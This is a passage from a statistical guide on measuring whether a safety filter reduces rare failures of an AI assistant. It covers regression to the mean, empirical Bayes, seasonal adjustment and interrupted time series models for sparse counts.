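A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when failures aren't seasonal, because companies often intervene just after an unusually high number of failures. A number that high is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. The next count will therefore tend to be closer to the average even if the intervention has no effect. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

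Suppose the assistant averages 10 failures in every month of the year, and the operator installs a useless filter after the first month with 15 or more. There is about a 65% chance of such a month within a year. These bad months average 16.2 failures and the months after them still average 10, so comparing the two makes the filter appear to prevent 38% of failures.

With the seasonal pattern restored, the two errors reinforce each other. The chance of 15 or more failures is 53% in January and about 0.02% in July. An operator who intervenes after a bad month will almost always do so in winter or early spring, shortly before failures would become rarer anyway.

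Road engineers have long chosen which junctions to rebuild by looking at crash records. The US Federal Highway Administration warns that a site with an unusually high number of crashes will probably have fewer in the next period even if it is left unchanged. A simple before-and-after comparison of such sites is therefore likely to overstate the benefit of the treatment.

The easiest precaution is to leave the bad month out of the baseline. In the example without seasons, the months before it average 9.4 failures. This is slightly below the true average of 10, because none of those months reached 15, but it is much closer than 16.2. This precaution only works if the operator knows which observations prompted the decision. If the prompt was a gradual rise over half a year, excluding those months would leave hardly any recent data.

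### Borrowing information from similar sites

Road safety researchers correct for regression to the mean with a method called *empirical Bayes*. According to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), researchers in England introduced it in 1981, and the engineer Ezra Hauer refined it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It combines a site's own crash count with the average for a reference group of similar sites, such as urban crossroads with traffic lights:

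expected count = w · μ + (1 − w) · y, where w = 1 / (1 + μ/φ)

Here y is the site's crash count and μ is the average count for similar sites over a period of the same length. The parameter φ is higher when the sites are more alike. If their true averages follow a gamma distribution, the variance of those averages is μ²/φ. When φ is high, a count far from the group average is probably due to chance, so the formula gives more weight to the group average. A longer record raises μ and shifts weight towards the site's own count.

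Suppose a crossroads has 15 crashes in three years, while similar ones average 6, and φ is 3. Then w = 1 / (1 + 6/3) = 1/3, and the expected count is

1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 15 = 12

Engineers install new signals, and 9 crashes occur in the next three years. The simple comparison gives 9/15 = 0.60, a 40% reduction. Against the corrected baseline of 12, the ratio is 9/12 = 0.75, so the signals prevented about 25% of crashes. The drop from 15 to 12 was regression to the mean.

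According to the abstract of *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, by Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, the method removes this bias, which matters whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for studying it, and gives more precise estimates than two or three years of data from a single site allow. For rare events, the gain in precision can matter as much as the correction. The usual estimate for a site with no events is a rate of zero, which is too optimistic, as Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007) point out in their work on railways, *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*. In the example above, the empirical Bayes estimate for a crossroads with no crashes would be 2.

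In practice, the correction lowers estimated benefits. The Federal Highway Administration's *Project Evaluation Using Empirical Bayes* (2011) describes a University of Wisconsin laboratory that calculated the costs and benefits of road projects with and without the correction, and found that it reduced the overestimation of safety benefits.

The method's accuracy depends on the reference group. If the crossroads has more crashes because it is busier than the others, its 15 crashes may be close to its true average. The formula would then set the baseline too low, and a real reduction of 40% would look like 25%. Researchers therefore usually calculate μ from a regression that includes traffic volume.

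Empirical Bayes does not correct for changes over time either. It estimates how many crashes the site would have had in another period like the first one. The Federal Highway Administration's *Road Safety Performance Associated with Improved Traffic Signal Design* therefore adds a comparison group to account for the trend between the two periods. Seasonality is less of a concern for road engineers because they usually compare whole years.

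A company that runs customised assistants for 40 business customers could use the same formula. If it installed a filter in the five assistants with the most failures, it could use the other 35 to estimate how much of those five assistants' failure counts was due to bad luck. A company with a single assistant has no such comparison group, because other companies' products have different users and their operators may define failures differently. It could use the assistant's own earlier months instead, but only if those months don't differ systematically. Seasonal failures don't meet this condition, so July would not be a fair reference for January.

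### Seventeen events in autonomous driving

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a before-and-after comparison to self-driving cars. It used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, and examined 17 events that might have changed the number of incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. For each event, it used a t-test to compare the average monthly risk score, a standardised incident count, in the six months before and the six months after. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation around them.

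Someone who runs 17 tests at the 5% level can expect about one false alarm even if none of the events had any effect. The researchers therefore adjusted the p-values for the number of tests, and afterwards none of the 17 changes was significant. They list seven of them, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.705:

| Event | Date | Change in risk score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot | May 2016 | +0.84 |
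| First federal policy on automated vehicles | September 2016 | −1.17 |
| Second federal policy | September 2017 | +1.97 |
| Fatal crash with an Uber test car | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Uber suspends testing | March 2018 | −0.68 |
| Waymo starts driverless rides in San Francisco | March 2022 | +0.37 |
| Cruise pauses operations | October 2023 | +0.37 |

The directions of change also look random. Of the eight events the researchers expected to reduce incidents, incidents fell after three, rose after four and showed no clear change after one. Abraham and colleagues think companies' quick reactions explain this. Uber stopped testing within nine days of its fatal crash, so the six months afterwards include both the shock and the company's response.

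That may be true, but the data are too sparse to distinguish it from chance. With 75 incidents in 128 months, an average six-month window contains between three and four. Even if an event had ended all incidents, taking the count from 4 to 0, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. Adjusting for 17 tests makes significance much harder to reach. Under the procedure the paper cites, a single real effect would need an unadjusted p-value below about 0.0009, which requires a fall from at least 12 incidents to none. The results are therefore almost as compatible with large effects as with no effects.

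The comparison also has the weaknesses described above. The first federal policy appeared four months after the Tesla crash, so the decline that followed may have been a return to normal. The crash is also in the policy's "before" window, and the policy is in the crash's "after" window, so their effects overlap. The two Uber events happened in the same month, so their windows are identical and no test could separate their effects.

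Because each window covers six months, every comparison is also between two different halves of the year. An event in March has autumn and winter before it and spring and summer after it, with different light, weather and traffic. Both federal policies appeared in September, so they had the same seasonal contrast, but the risk score fell after one and rose after the other. In this dataset, chance and other changes evidently outweighed any seasonal effect, which would have been easier to see with more incidents.

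The outcome measure is another problem. After Cruise, a robotaxi operator, suspended its service in October 2023, the collisions it had to report in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the risk score in the incident database rose because the press was writing more about the company. Six months at the earlier pace would contain about 40 collisions, so the drop is far larger than chance would explain. The cars had stopped driving, however, so the drop does not show that Cruise's software became safer. Mileage data could correct for this, but they begin only in December 2020, after several of the events.

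For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues did find a significant change. Their risk score fell by 1.78 standard deviations around a TikTok policy of August 2020, with an adjusted p-value of 0.002. But the number of incidents did not fall. It averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022. The score fell because it measures incidents relative to what a model predicts from media attention and the availability of deepfake software, and the prediction rose faster than the incidents. The score's decline also began in July, a month before the policy, according to the paper's own division of the series into phases.

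### When two periods are enough

A before-and-after comparison is most useful for large effects. Suppose the April filter is followed by 5 failures instead of 23. The rate ratio is 5/42, or 0.12, with an exact confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.30. The season alone would have produced a ratio of 0.55. Dividing the upper limit by 0.55 gives 0.54. If nothing else changed and the seasonal pattern is known, the filter therefore prevented at least 46% of failures.

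If failures arrive in clusters that double the variance, the p-value for 42 against 23 rises from 0.025 to about 0.1. The fall from 42 to 5 would remain highly significant, but its upper limit would rise to about 0.44. The seasonal correction raises that limit to 0.8, which still points to a real effect, though perhaps a much smaller one.

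## Adjusting for the season

The seasonal ratio of 0.55 for the April filter came from the formula that defines the hypothetical assistant. A real operator has no such formula and must estimate the seasonal effect from past failures. Methods range from a single division to regression models with dozens of parameters.

### The same months a year earlier

The simplest method is to compare the months after the intervention with the same months of the previous year. Suppose the filter installed on 1 April halves the failure rate. The operator can then expect about 12 failures from April to June, against 23 in the same months a year earlier. The ratio of 0.52 is close to the true 0.5 because both periods fall in the same season. A comparison with January to March would have given 0.29.

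However, 35 failures are too few to rule out chance. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.24 to 1.1. Comparing full years, with 60 failures against 120, would give a highly significant result, but the operator would have to wait until the following April.

Comparing this spring's failure rate with last spring's requires no parameters for the season. It assumes that the two rates would have been equal without the filter. If new kinds of users had raised the underlying rate by 30%, a filter that halved failures would appear to reduce them by only 35%. If the AI company also replaced the model during those twelve months, the ratio of the two rates measures the combined effect of the filter and the new model.

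The months just before the intervention can show such a shift. If there were 50 failures from January to March this year and 42 in the same months last year, the rate had already risen by 19%. Dividing the uncorrected ratio of 0.52 by 1.19 gives a corrected ratio of 0.44. The two additional counts also vary by chance, so the standard error of the ratio's logarithm rises from 0.36 to 0.41.

Using several earlier years makes the baseline less noisy. If the three previous springs had 69 failures in total, the p-value for 12 failures this spring would fall to 0.04. But older years are less comparable. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, studied this trade-off for estimates of how many people would have died without the COVID-19 pandemic. A baseline from the last year alone varies a lot by chance, while an average of several years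 is biased if mortality is rising or falling. In his simulations of German mortality, the average did worst in almost all cases. Extending a straight line fitted to past years could work very well, but the result depended heavily on the starting year.

### Month indicators and sine waves

A regression model can use the whole record instead of two matching periods. It expresses the logarithm of the expected failure rate as a sum of terms for the season, the trend and the intervention.

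*Month indicators*, variables that equal 1 in one calendar month and 0 in all others, are one way to represent the season. A model with eleven of them gives each of those months its own rate relative to the remaining month. The seasonal pattern can have any shape, as long as the ratios between the monthly rates are the same every year. *Analysing Seasonal Data* (Barnett, Baker and Dobson, 2012) uses such a model to show that people aged 75 and over in Los Angeles died of cardiovascular disease 1.43 times as often in January as in July.

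Eleven month indicators are a lot to estimate when failures are rare. The hypothetical assistant has about 5 failures each July, so even three years of data contain only about 15, with a standard deviation of about 4. Month indicators also waste data from any month that occurs on only one side of the intervention. If the operator's record runs from April of one year to June of the next, the months from July to March occur only before the filter. The indicators fit those months perfectly, so only April to June determine the estimated effect, which is again 12/23.

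Pairs of sine and cosine functions, or *Fourier terms*, need fewer parameters. With one pair, the model for monthly data is

log(failure rate in month t) = β₀ + a · sin(2πt/12) + b · cos(2πt/12) + β · after

Here "after" is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on, so e^β is the rate ratio. The sine and cosine pair describes a wave with one peak a year. Its amplitude is √(a² + b²), and a and b together determine when it peaks. Replacing 2πt/12 with 2πkt/12 gives a wave with k peaks a year, and adding such pairs allows more complicated shapes. K pairs use 2K parameters, except that in monthly data the sixth sine is always zero, so six pairs have 11 parameters and fit exactly the same patterns as month indicators.

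A single sine and cosine pair fits the hypothetical assistant's season to within 10% in every month. All months help to determine the wave, so July to March now contribute to the estimate. The standard error of the log rate ratio falls only from 0.36 to 0.34, however, because the 12 failures after the intervention would produce a standard error of 0.29 on their own.

Real seasonal patterns often rise and fall at different speeds, which a single wave cannot capture. In Los Angeles, deaths did not start to increase substantially until October, and Barnett and colleagues found a seasonal pattern in the variation their wave model left unexplained. They suggest adding a six-month cycle. *Guidance impact on primary care prescribing rates of simple analgesia*, a study of English prescriptions over 51 months, uses two pairs of sine and cosine terms. *Typhoid Fever and Its Association with Environmental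 Factors* uses eight pairs, or 16 parameters, for weekly cases in Dhaka, and chose that number with a criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters. An assistant whose failures peak around exams in May and December would need at least two pairs, and a peak lasting only a few days before a tax deadline would need many more.

### Splines

A *spline* is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join at points called knots. More knots make the curve more flexible. Analysts commonly use splines for seasonal data in two ways.

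A *cyclic spline* is a function of the day of the year, so it has the same shape every year, and it joins up smoothly at New Year. Madaniyazi, Tobias and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing seasonality and the role of its potential drivers in environmental epidemiology*, used one with four parameters to model daily deaths in London. The spline can follow a sharp winter peak and a long summer trough, and it fitted the data better than sine waves with the same number of parameters. For short records, they prefer a single sine wave.

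A spline can also be a function of the time since the study began. It then follows both the season and the long-term trend, and the seasonal pattern can differ from year to year. *Time series regression studies in environmental epidemiology* (Bhaskaran, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2013) used such a spline, with 34 knots, for five years of daily data on deaths and ozone in London. Without seasonal adjustment, a rise of 10 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre was associated with 0.9% fewer deaths, because ozone is highest in summer and deaths are highest in winter. With the spline, the same rise was associated with 0.7% more deaths. Also adjusting for temperature reduced the increase to 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

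London had well over 100 deaths a day, enough to support a flexible curve that bends about every seven weeks. With 10 failures a month, the same curve would mostly follow chance variation. It is also poorly suited to an intervention that remains in place, such as a filter, because it can bend downward on the date the filter is switched on and absorb much of the filter's effect. Ozone's effect can stand out against the curve because ozone levels change from day to day.

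Flexible curves are also risky for projecting the counterfactual beyond the data. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the estimate from the World Mortality Dataset was about 85,000. The WHO had fitted a spline to the long-term trend from 2015 to 2019. Deaths had been rising but were low in 2019, and this one observation turned the projected curve downward. An unnecessary correction for late death registrations also raised the estimate. Ferenci reproduced the spline's failure in simulated data and found that the same method did much better with a less flexible curve.

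### School days and other direct measures

An analyst can adjust for the season by measuring what drives it, rather than by modeling it as a function of the date. For a homework assistant, this could be the share of each week's users whose schools are in session. This variable needs only one parameter and can account for holidays whose dates change from year to year, such as Easter.

Adjusting for a driver of the season, such as temperature, assumes that the analyst has identified the right one. In London, the daily death rate at its winter peak was 1.34 times the rate at its summer low. After Madaniyazi and colleagues adjusted for temperature, the ratio was still 1.14, so temperature explained only part of the seasonal difference. Likewise, school terms would not explain a rise in loneliness at Christmas or in tax questions in April.

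*Seasonality in trauma admissions* tests whether daylight and weather variables can replace the yearly sine and cosine terms. Such variables can also be used alongside calendar terms. Miratrix (2020), in *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs*, modelled monthly arrests in New Jersey with temperature, indicators for the quarters of the year, both, or a sine wave. The model with both temperature and quarters fitted best, with a residual standard deviation of 192 arrests, compared with at least 250 for the other three.

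Some calendar variables account for how people record failures. *Estimating the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* includes indicators for three holiday weeks in which England and Wales register deaths late. An operator whose reviewers take time off at Christmas might need a similar indicator, but a better option could be to date each case by when the conversation happened instead of when it was reviewed.

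### When the season resembles the intervention

Suppose an operator has data for one calendar year and installs a filter on 1 July. If there are fewer failures in the second half of the year, a regression model can fit the fall as an effect of the filter or as a seasonal wave that is high in the first half and low in the second. The data contain little information to separate the two.

The size of this overlap can be calculated. Code the before/after indicator as −1 for the first six months and +1 for the last six, so that its variance is 1. The annual wave that fits it best has an amplitude of 1.29. The variance of a wave is half its squared amplitude, here 0.83, so one sine-cosine pair accounts for 83% of the variation in the indicator. If every month has equal weight, the variance of the estimated effect rises by a factor of

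1 / (1 − 0.83) ≈ 6

The operator would therefore need about six times as many failures for the same precision. This loss of precision depends on the dates and the model, so it applies even if the failures are not seasonal. With three pairs, the share rises to 94% and the variance increases about seventeenfold. With month indicators, no estimate is possible because each month occurs only once.

| Months before and after | Share explained by one pair | Variance multiplied by (one pair) | Variance multiplied by (month indicators) |
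|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 83% | 5.9 | no estimate |
| 9 and 9 | 9% | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 12 and 6 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 12 and 12 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

(Equal weights, no trend term.)

With one full year before the intervention and one after, each month occurs once in each period, and the overlap disappears. Nine months on each side is enough to remove most of it if a single wave describes the season well. Adding a trend term would introduce another overlap.

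Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alternative adjustment for seasonality and long-term time-trend in time-series analysis*, found the same problem when estimating how a year of exposure to particulate air pollution affects deaths in Seoul. A one-year average changes slowly, and a spline with four parameters a year explained 99.3% of its variation, which left little from which to estimate an effect. A day-of-year curve, year indicators and a few slower terms together explained 97.1%. This left about four times as much variance unexplained, which makes the standard error about half as large. Kim and colleagues give a factor of 17 for the difference in standard errors, which does not follow from the variances they report.

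Seasonal adjustment may make little difference when the record is long and events are common. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) analysed hospital admissions for acute coronary events in Italy, with 36 months before a smoking ban and 23 after it. Each month had at least 600 admissions. The estimated reduction was 11% without seasonal adjustment and 11.5% with it. They warn that an uneven mix of months before and after an intervention is most likely to bias results when the series is short.

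### Models that last only months

AI companies often replace a model before it has been in use for a year, as OpenAI did with the models that Williams and colleagues sampled. So there may not be a full year of data both before and after a change.

Statisticians usually want even more data. Miratrix writes that estimating a season reliably takes several cycles. He had eight years of data for New Jersey, but seasonal models were unstable for a shorter series from Mecklenburg County in North Carolina. Official statisticians use software called JDemetra+. Part of its documentation, *Output from the TramoSeats procedure*, gives a series shorter than three years as one example of a problem for seasonal adjustment.

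Much of the seasonal variation in failures comes from users and their surroundings, so data from earlier model versions can help estimate it. The analyst gives each version its own failure rate but assumes that all versions share a seasonal pattern. Suppose a company releases a new version every January and July. With one year of data and one sine-cosine pair, the variance of the estimated difference in failure rates between the last two versions is 5.9 times what it would be with no season to adjust for. With two years it is 3.4 times, and with three years 2.6 times. The improvement is slow because each additional version adds a parameter. It is faster if releases fall at different times in different years.

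If the product is new, the operator could borrow the seasonal pattern from another product. Suppose a similar assistant had 420 failures from January to March and 230 from April to June, a ratio of 0.55. The operator multiplies its own 42 failures by 0.55 to get a counterfactual of 23 for the spring. This works only if the two products have the same seasonal pattern. If the operator used a ratio of 0.8 from an office assistant with few student users, the counterfactual would be 34, and a filter that had no effect would seem to have prevented about a third of the expected failures when 23 occurred. The operator can't use the seasonal pattern in volume of use instead, because dividing by exposure already removes the effect of volume. The best source may be a more common failure in the same product, such as mildly unsuitable health advice, if there is reason to think it has the same seasonal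 pattern.

A Bayesian prior can express doubt about the borrowed pattern. The operator might start from a seasonal ratio of 0.55 but consider anything from 0.37 to 0.81 plausible, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. If failures fall from 42 to 12, treating the seasonal ratio as exactly 0.55 gives a rate ratio of 0.52 with an interval of about 0.27 to 0.98. With the prior, the interval widens to about 0.24 to 1.1, which includes 1, so the filter might have had no effect.

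With ten times as many failures from the same six months, this interval would be 0.33 to 0.80. With an unlimited number it would still be 0.35 to 0.76, because the effect of the season would remain uncertain. A narrower prior would narrow the interval without any new evidence, so the operator should explain where the prior comes from and show how the result changes with a wider one.

Adjusting only for weekly cycles is much easier, because three months contain 13 weeks. Comparing whole weeks removes the difference between weekdays and weekends without estimating any parameters. The yearly season remains, but it hardly matters over a short enough period. The hypothetical assistant's failure rate never changes by more than about 7% from one week to the next. One week before the intervention and one week after would be enough to detect a halving of a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000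 conversations, but if the failure occurred only twice per 100,000, the operator would have to extend the comparison until the season mattered again.

Adjusting for school holidays is a useful compromise because holidays interrupt the year several times. For an intervention that starts on 1 January, with 13 weeks of data on each side and two weeks of holiday before it and one after, a holiday indicator explains only about 1% of the variation in the before/after indicator. Adjusting for it therefore barely reduces precision. The adjustment cannot correct for a gradual seasonal change between autumn and spring.

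Miratrix did not adjust the short Mecklenburg series for the season, but he allowed for *autocorrelation*, the tendency of neighbouring months to deviate in the same direction. This widened the range of outcomes that were plausible under his model without the reform. The approach is reasonable if the season is one of many disturbances, but it does not remove a bias that the operator can predict, such as the fall in failures every spring.

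For rare failures, a seasonal pattern estimated from earlier versions of the same product is usually the best of these options, as long as the analysis includes the pattern's uncertainty. An operator that can run the old and new versions at the same time does not need to estimate the seasonal pattern.

### When the season itself changes

Every method that uses earlier years assumes that the seasonal pattern repeats or changes only slowly. Barnett and colleagues let the amplitude and timing of their seasonal wave change over 14 years of data from Los Angeles. The amplitude varied between about 230 deaths in the winter of 1989 and 180 in the winter of 1995, with no steady decline. Estimating such changes takes many years of data, and the analyst has to decide how quickly to let the pattern change.

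An AI assistant's seasonal pattern could change faster, for instance if office workers join a product that students used first. Suppose this reduces the hypothetical assistant's seasonal swing from 50% to 30% of the average. The expected number of failures from April to June then rises from 23 to 26, and the same-month comparison gives a ratio of 0.56 for an intervention that actually halves failures. If the peak instead moves from January to February, the expected number rises to 30 and the ratio to 0.65, a larger error. The assistant's failure rate changes fastest in spring, so a shift of a few weeks matters more then than in midwinter.

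Sometimes the event under study changes the seasonal pattern. *Direct and indirect mortality impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the pattern of earlier years to estimate a baseline, the number of Americans who would have died without the pandemic. That pattern includes deaths from other seasonal infections, which spread much less during the pandemic, so the baseline was probably too high. Similarly, if an AI company released a study mode together with a safety filter, the study mode might bring in more students and make the term-time peak larger than in any earlier year.

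An analyst can use several baselines to check how much the result depends on such assumptions. *Estimating the burden of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* compares four, including a simple average of the same week in 2015 to 2019. In air pollution research, a dispute over smoothing methods led researchers to reanalyze earlier studies systematically. According to *Acute Effects of Ambient Particulate Matter on Mortality*, they could not recommend any single method as the best and advised extensive sensitivity analyses. The operator should choose its main method before seeing the failures that follow the intervention, because with 12 failures against 23, switching methods can move the p-value across 0.05.

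## Interrupted time series models for rare counts

The seasonal regressions above treated the intervention as one sudden, lasting change and assumed that the failure rate had no trend of its own. An interrupted time series model can drop both assumptions, but when failures are rare, each additional term makes the estimated effect less certain.

### The equation and the counterfactual line

Let μ_t be the expected number of failures in month t, E_t the exposure in that month, and t_A the month in which the intervention starts. The indicator A_t is 0 before t_A and 1 from then on. The usual model for counts is a *segmented Poisson regression*:

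log(μ_t) = log(E_t) + β₀ + β₁t + β₂A_t + β₃(t − t_A)A_t + a · sin(2πt/12) + b · cos(2πt/12)

Statisticians call log(E_t) an *offset*. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected number of failures. The other terms describe the failure rate.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | logarithm of the failure rate at the start, apart from the season | −10.8 is a rate of 2 per 100,000 |
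| β₁ | trend before the intervention | 0.01 is a rise of 1% a month, or 13% a year |
| β₂ | change in level when the intervention starts | −0.69 is a halving |
| β₃ | change in the trend from then on | 0.03 means that the rate ratio rises by 3% a month |
| a, b | size and timing of the seasonal wave | with an amplitude of 0.5, the peak is 2.7 times the low |

The analyst draws the counterfactual line by setting A_t to 0 in every month and keeping the exposure, trend and season unchanged. The rate ratio in month t is the model's expected count divided by the counterfactual count, and it simplifies to e^(β₂ + β₃(t − t_A)). With the values in the table, the intervention halves failures in its first month, but the ratio rises to 0.70 by the twelfth. The number of failures prevented is found by subtracting each month's observed failures from the counterfactual count and adding up the differences.

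*Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions* (Stockton, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to estimate the line. The analyst can fit the whole equation to all the data, which requires an assumption about the shape of the effect, such as a sudden drop. Or the analyst can leave out β₂ and β₃, fit the rest to the months before the intervention and forecast the months after it. The forecast doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the effect, but it tends to have larger standard errors. Stockton and colleagues recommend fitting all the data only if the shape of the effect is fairly certain.

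### What a trend and a slope change cost

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical assistant collects data for two years, installs a filter on 1 January and collects data for another year. If the filter halves the failure rate, the expected counts are 240 failures before installation and 60 after it, compared with 120 in the third year without the filter. Both periods consist of whole years, so seasonal effects cancel out. If the model has no trend term, the standard error of the log rate ratio is √(1/240 + 1/60), or 0.144, and the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.38 to 0.66.

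| Terms besides the season | What the ratio describes | 95% interval | Variance relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level change | whole year | 0.38–0.66 | 1 |
| Level change, trend | whole year | 0.33–0.77 | 2.3 |
| Level change, trend, slope change | first month | 0.29–0.86 | 3.7 |
| Level change, trend, slope change | middle of the year | 0.32–0.77 | 2.4 |

(The intervals treat the seasonal pattern as known. Estimating a sine wave from the same data moves the limits by about 0.01.)

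Adding a linear trend to the model more than doubles the variance of the estimated effect, because the midpoint of the year after the intervention is 18 months later than the midpoint of the two years before it. The trend's margin of error is a little under 2% a month, which compounds to more than a third over 18 months.

Adding a slope change reduces precision further, because the analyst has to estimate a separate trend for the year after the intervention from only 60 failures. The margin of error for β₃ is 7 or 8% a month, so even if the true effect is constant, the data are compatible with a rate ratio that more than doubles or halves within the year. The level change is especially uncertain because it compares the two fitted lines where one ends and the other begins, and a fitted line is least certain at its ends. If the effect may change over time, the operator can report the rate ratio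 for the middle of the year, which is about as precise as the estimate without a slope change.

Outside evidence that the failure rate was stable is a better reason to leave out the trend than a lack of statistical significance. If the rate was already falling by 1% a month, the two years of data before the filter would show a significant trend only about one time in five, and a model without a trend would make a useless filter appear to prevent 16% of failures.

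### Zeros, weeks and months

The hypothetical assistant has at least one failure in almost every month. In weekly data, about one week in seven has no failures, and in July nearly one in three has none. In daily data, almost three days in four have none. A Poisson model can handle these zeros because it gives zero a high probability when the expected count is low. Ordinary regression on the logarithm of the failure rate can't, because zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every count makes it possible to take logarithms, but when counts are low the result depends on the constant.

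Some datasets contain more zeros than a Poisson distribution with the same average would produce. An operator should first check whether anyone was looking for failures in the weeks with zeros. A week in which the grader was switched off has an exposure of zero, and the analyst should leave it out. If the extra zeros are real, a *zero-inflated* model can add a separate probability that a week has no failures. Little simulation evidence exists for such models in interrupted time series. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2019) and *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) both leave them to future work.

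Weekly and monthly data give the same estimate with the same precision if the counts follow a Poisson distribution and the rate is constant within each month. Splitting monthly totals into weekly ones does not add failures. Weekly data do help when the intervention starts in the middle of a month, or when the analyst wants to account for a school holiday.

Data suppliers sometimes determine the length of the counting interval. The medical records database that Stockton and colleagues used hides any count from 1 to 10 to protect patients' privacy, so they requested two-month totals, which gave them 39 time points from January 2017 to June 2023. Under the same rule, an operator averaging 10 failures a month would lose more than half of its monthly counts.

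### Overdispersion

When counts are overdispersed, meaning their variance exceeds their mean μ, Poisson regression still estimates the rate ratio well, but its confidence intervals are too narrow. *Quasi-Poisson* regression assumes a variance of φμ, estimates φ from the scatter around the fitted line and multiplies the standard errors by √φ. *Negative binomial* regression assumes a variance of μ + μ²/r, where a small r means strong overdispersion. Under this assumption, overdispersion matters less when the expected count is low. With r = 25, the variance is 1.4 times the mean at 10 failures a month, but 41 times the mean at 1,000.

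Quasi-Poisson regression also gives large counts more influence than negative binomial regression, which weights months more equally. *Temporal changes in auditory adverse event reporting* studied how often people reported hearing problems to the US vaccine safety database after the first Covid vaccine was authorised. Quasi-Poisson regression gave a rate ratio of 7.1 (interval 1.6 to 31), while negative binomial regression gave 5.6 (3.3 to 9.6). An analyst who had not chosen a model in advance could report either result.

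A few dozen counts of rare failures contain little information about overdispersion. Even if the hypothetical assistant's counts are exactly Poisson, 36 months of data will produce estimates of φ from about 0.6 to 1.6. An operator that finds 1.4 can't tell whether the overdispersion is real. An estimate below 1 is probably due to chance, so the operator should not use it to narrow the interval.

Larger counts do not necessarily make r easier to estimate. *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) simulated series with a typical count of 45 and a variance 1.2 times the mean. The true dispersion parameter, equivalent to r, was about 225, but typical estimates ranged from 240 to 780, and most intervals extended beyond 1,000. The effect estimates remained accurate because, at these counts, a negative binomial distribution with r = 225 is almost the same as one with r = 1,000.

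In a Bayesian analysis, the estimate of r can depend on the prior. Stockton and colleagues tried several priors for r with their 39 time points. The estimate varied strongly with the scale of an exponential prior but hardly changed under an inverse-gamma prior, so they chose the inverse-gamma.

### Autocorrelation that the counts hide

If a trick spreads among users and raises the failure rate for several months, the counts are autocorrelated. Twelve such months contain less information than twelve independent ones, so standard errors that ignore autocorrelation are too small.

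Rare counts make autocorrelation hard to see. Suppose the underlying failure rate fluctuates around its expected level with a standard deviation of σ, as a fraction of that level. If neighbouring months of this underlying rate have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between their counts is only

ρ / (1 + 1/(σ²μ))

according to a formula in Xu and colleagues, simplified here for a constant μ. If σ is 20% and ρ is 0.6, the correlation between monthly counts is 0.59 with 1,000 failures a month but only 0.17 with 10. The standard error of a correlation estimated from 36 months is also about 0.17, so the operator would probably miss it.

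In the example without a trend, the hidden correlation still widens the correct interval from 0.38–0.66 to about 0.34–0.73. A quasi-Poisson correction would give roughly 0.36–0.69, because it accounts for the extra scatter in each month but not for the correlation between months.

*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (2021) advises against relying on the widely used Durbin–Watson test to decide whether to correct for autocorrelation, because the test often fails to detect it. The simulations covered 800 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each, using series of 6 to 100 points. In series of 48 points with a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation in 7% of datasets, wrongly indicated none in 63%, and was inconclusive in the rest.

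The same simulation compared methods of correcting for autocorrelation. All estimated the effect without bias, but they underestimated autocorrelation, and most of their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. For series of up to about 12 points, ordinary regression without a correction did best because the other methods estimated autocorrelation so poorly. The paper recommends *restricted maximum likelihood*, which reduces bias in estimated variances, for longer series, and advises using at least 24 points.

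Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, instead prefer Prais–Winsten regression, which estimates the correlation between neighbouring errors and transforms the data to remove it. They compared methods on 2,000 datasets for each combination of 20 autocorrelation scenarios and series lengths from 20 to 300 points. Prais–Winsten intervals generally came closest to containing the true effect 95% of the time, but the comparison did not include restricted maximum likelihood.

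Both simulations used continuous outcomes with constant variance. Their rankings may not apply to monthly counts between 0 and 15, which are whole numbers and vary more when the expected count is higher. *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) studies proportions, but its shortest series has 100 points, equivalent to more than eight years of monthly data.

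The evidence for counts is mixed. Safari, Altman and Leroux (2017) found in *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* that generalised linear models, which include Poisson regression, gave efficient estimates and reliable standard errors except in extreme cases. Xu and colleagues got worse results, even with methods designed to correct for autocorrelation. They simulated series with 2 to 14 expected events per time point, close to the hypothetical assistant's counts, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. With 20 time points and no true effect, the corrected tests gave a significant level change in 8 to 17% of datasets instead of 5%, and a significant slope change in up to 28%.

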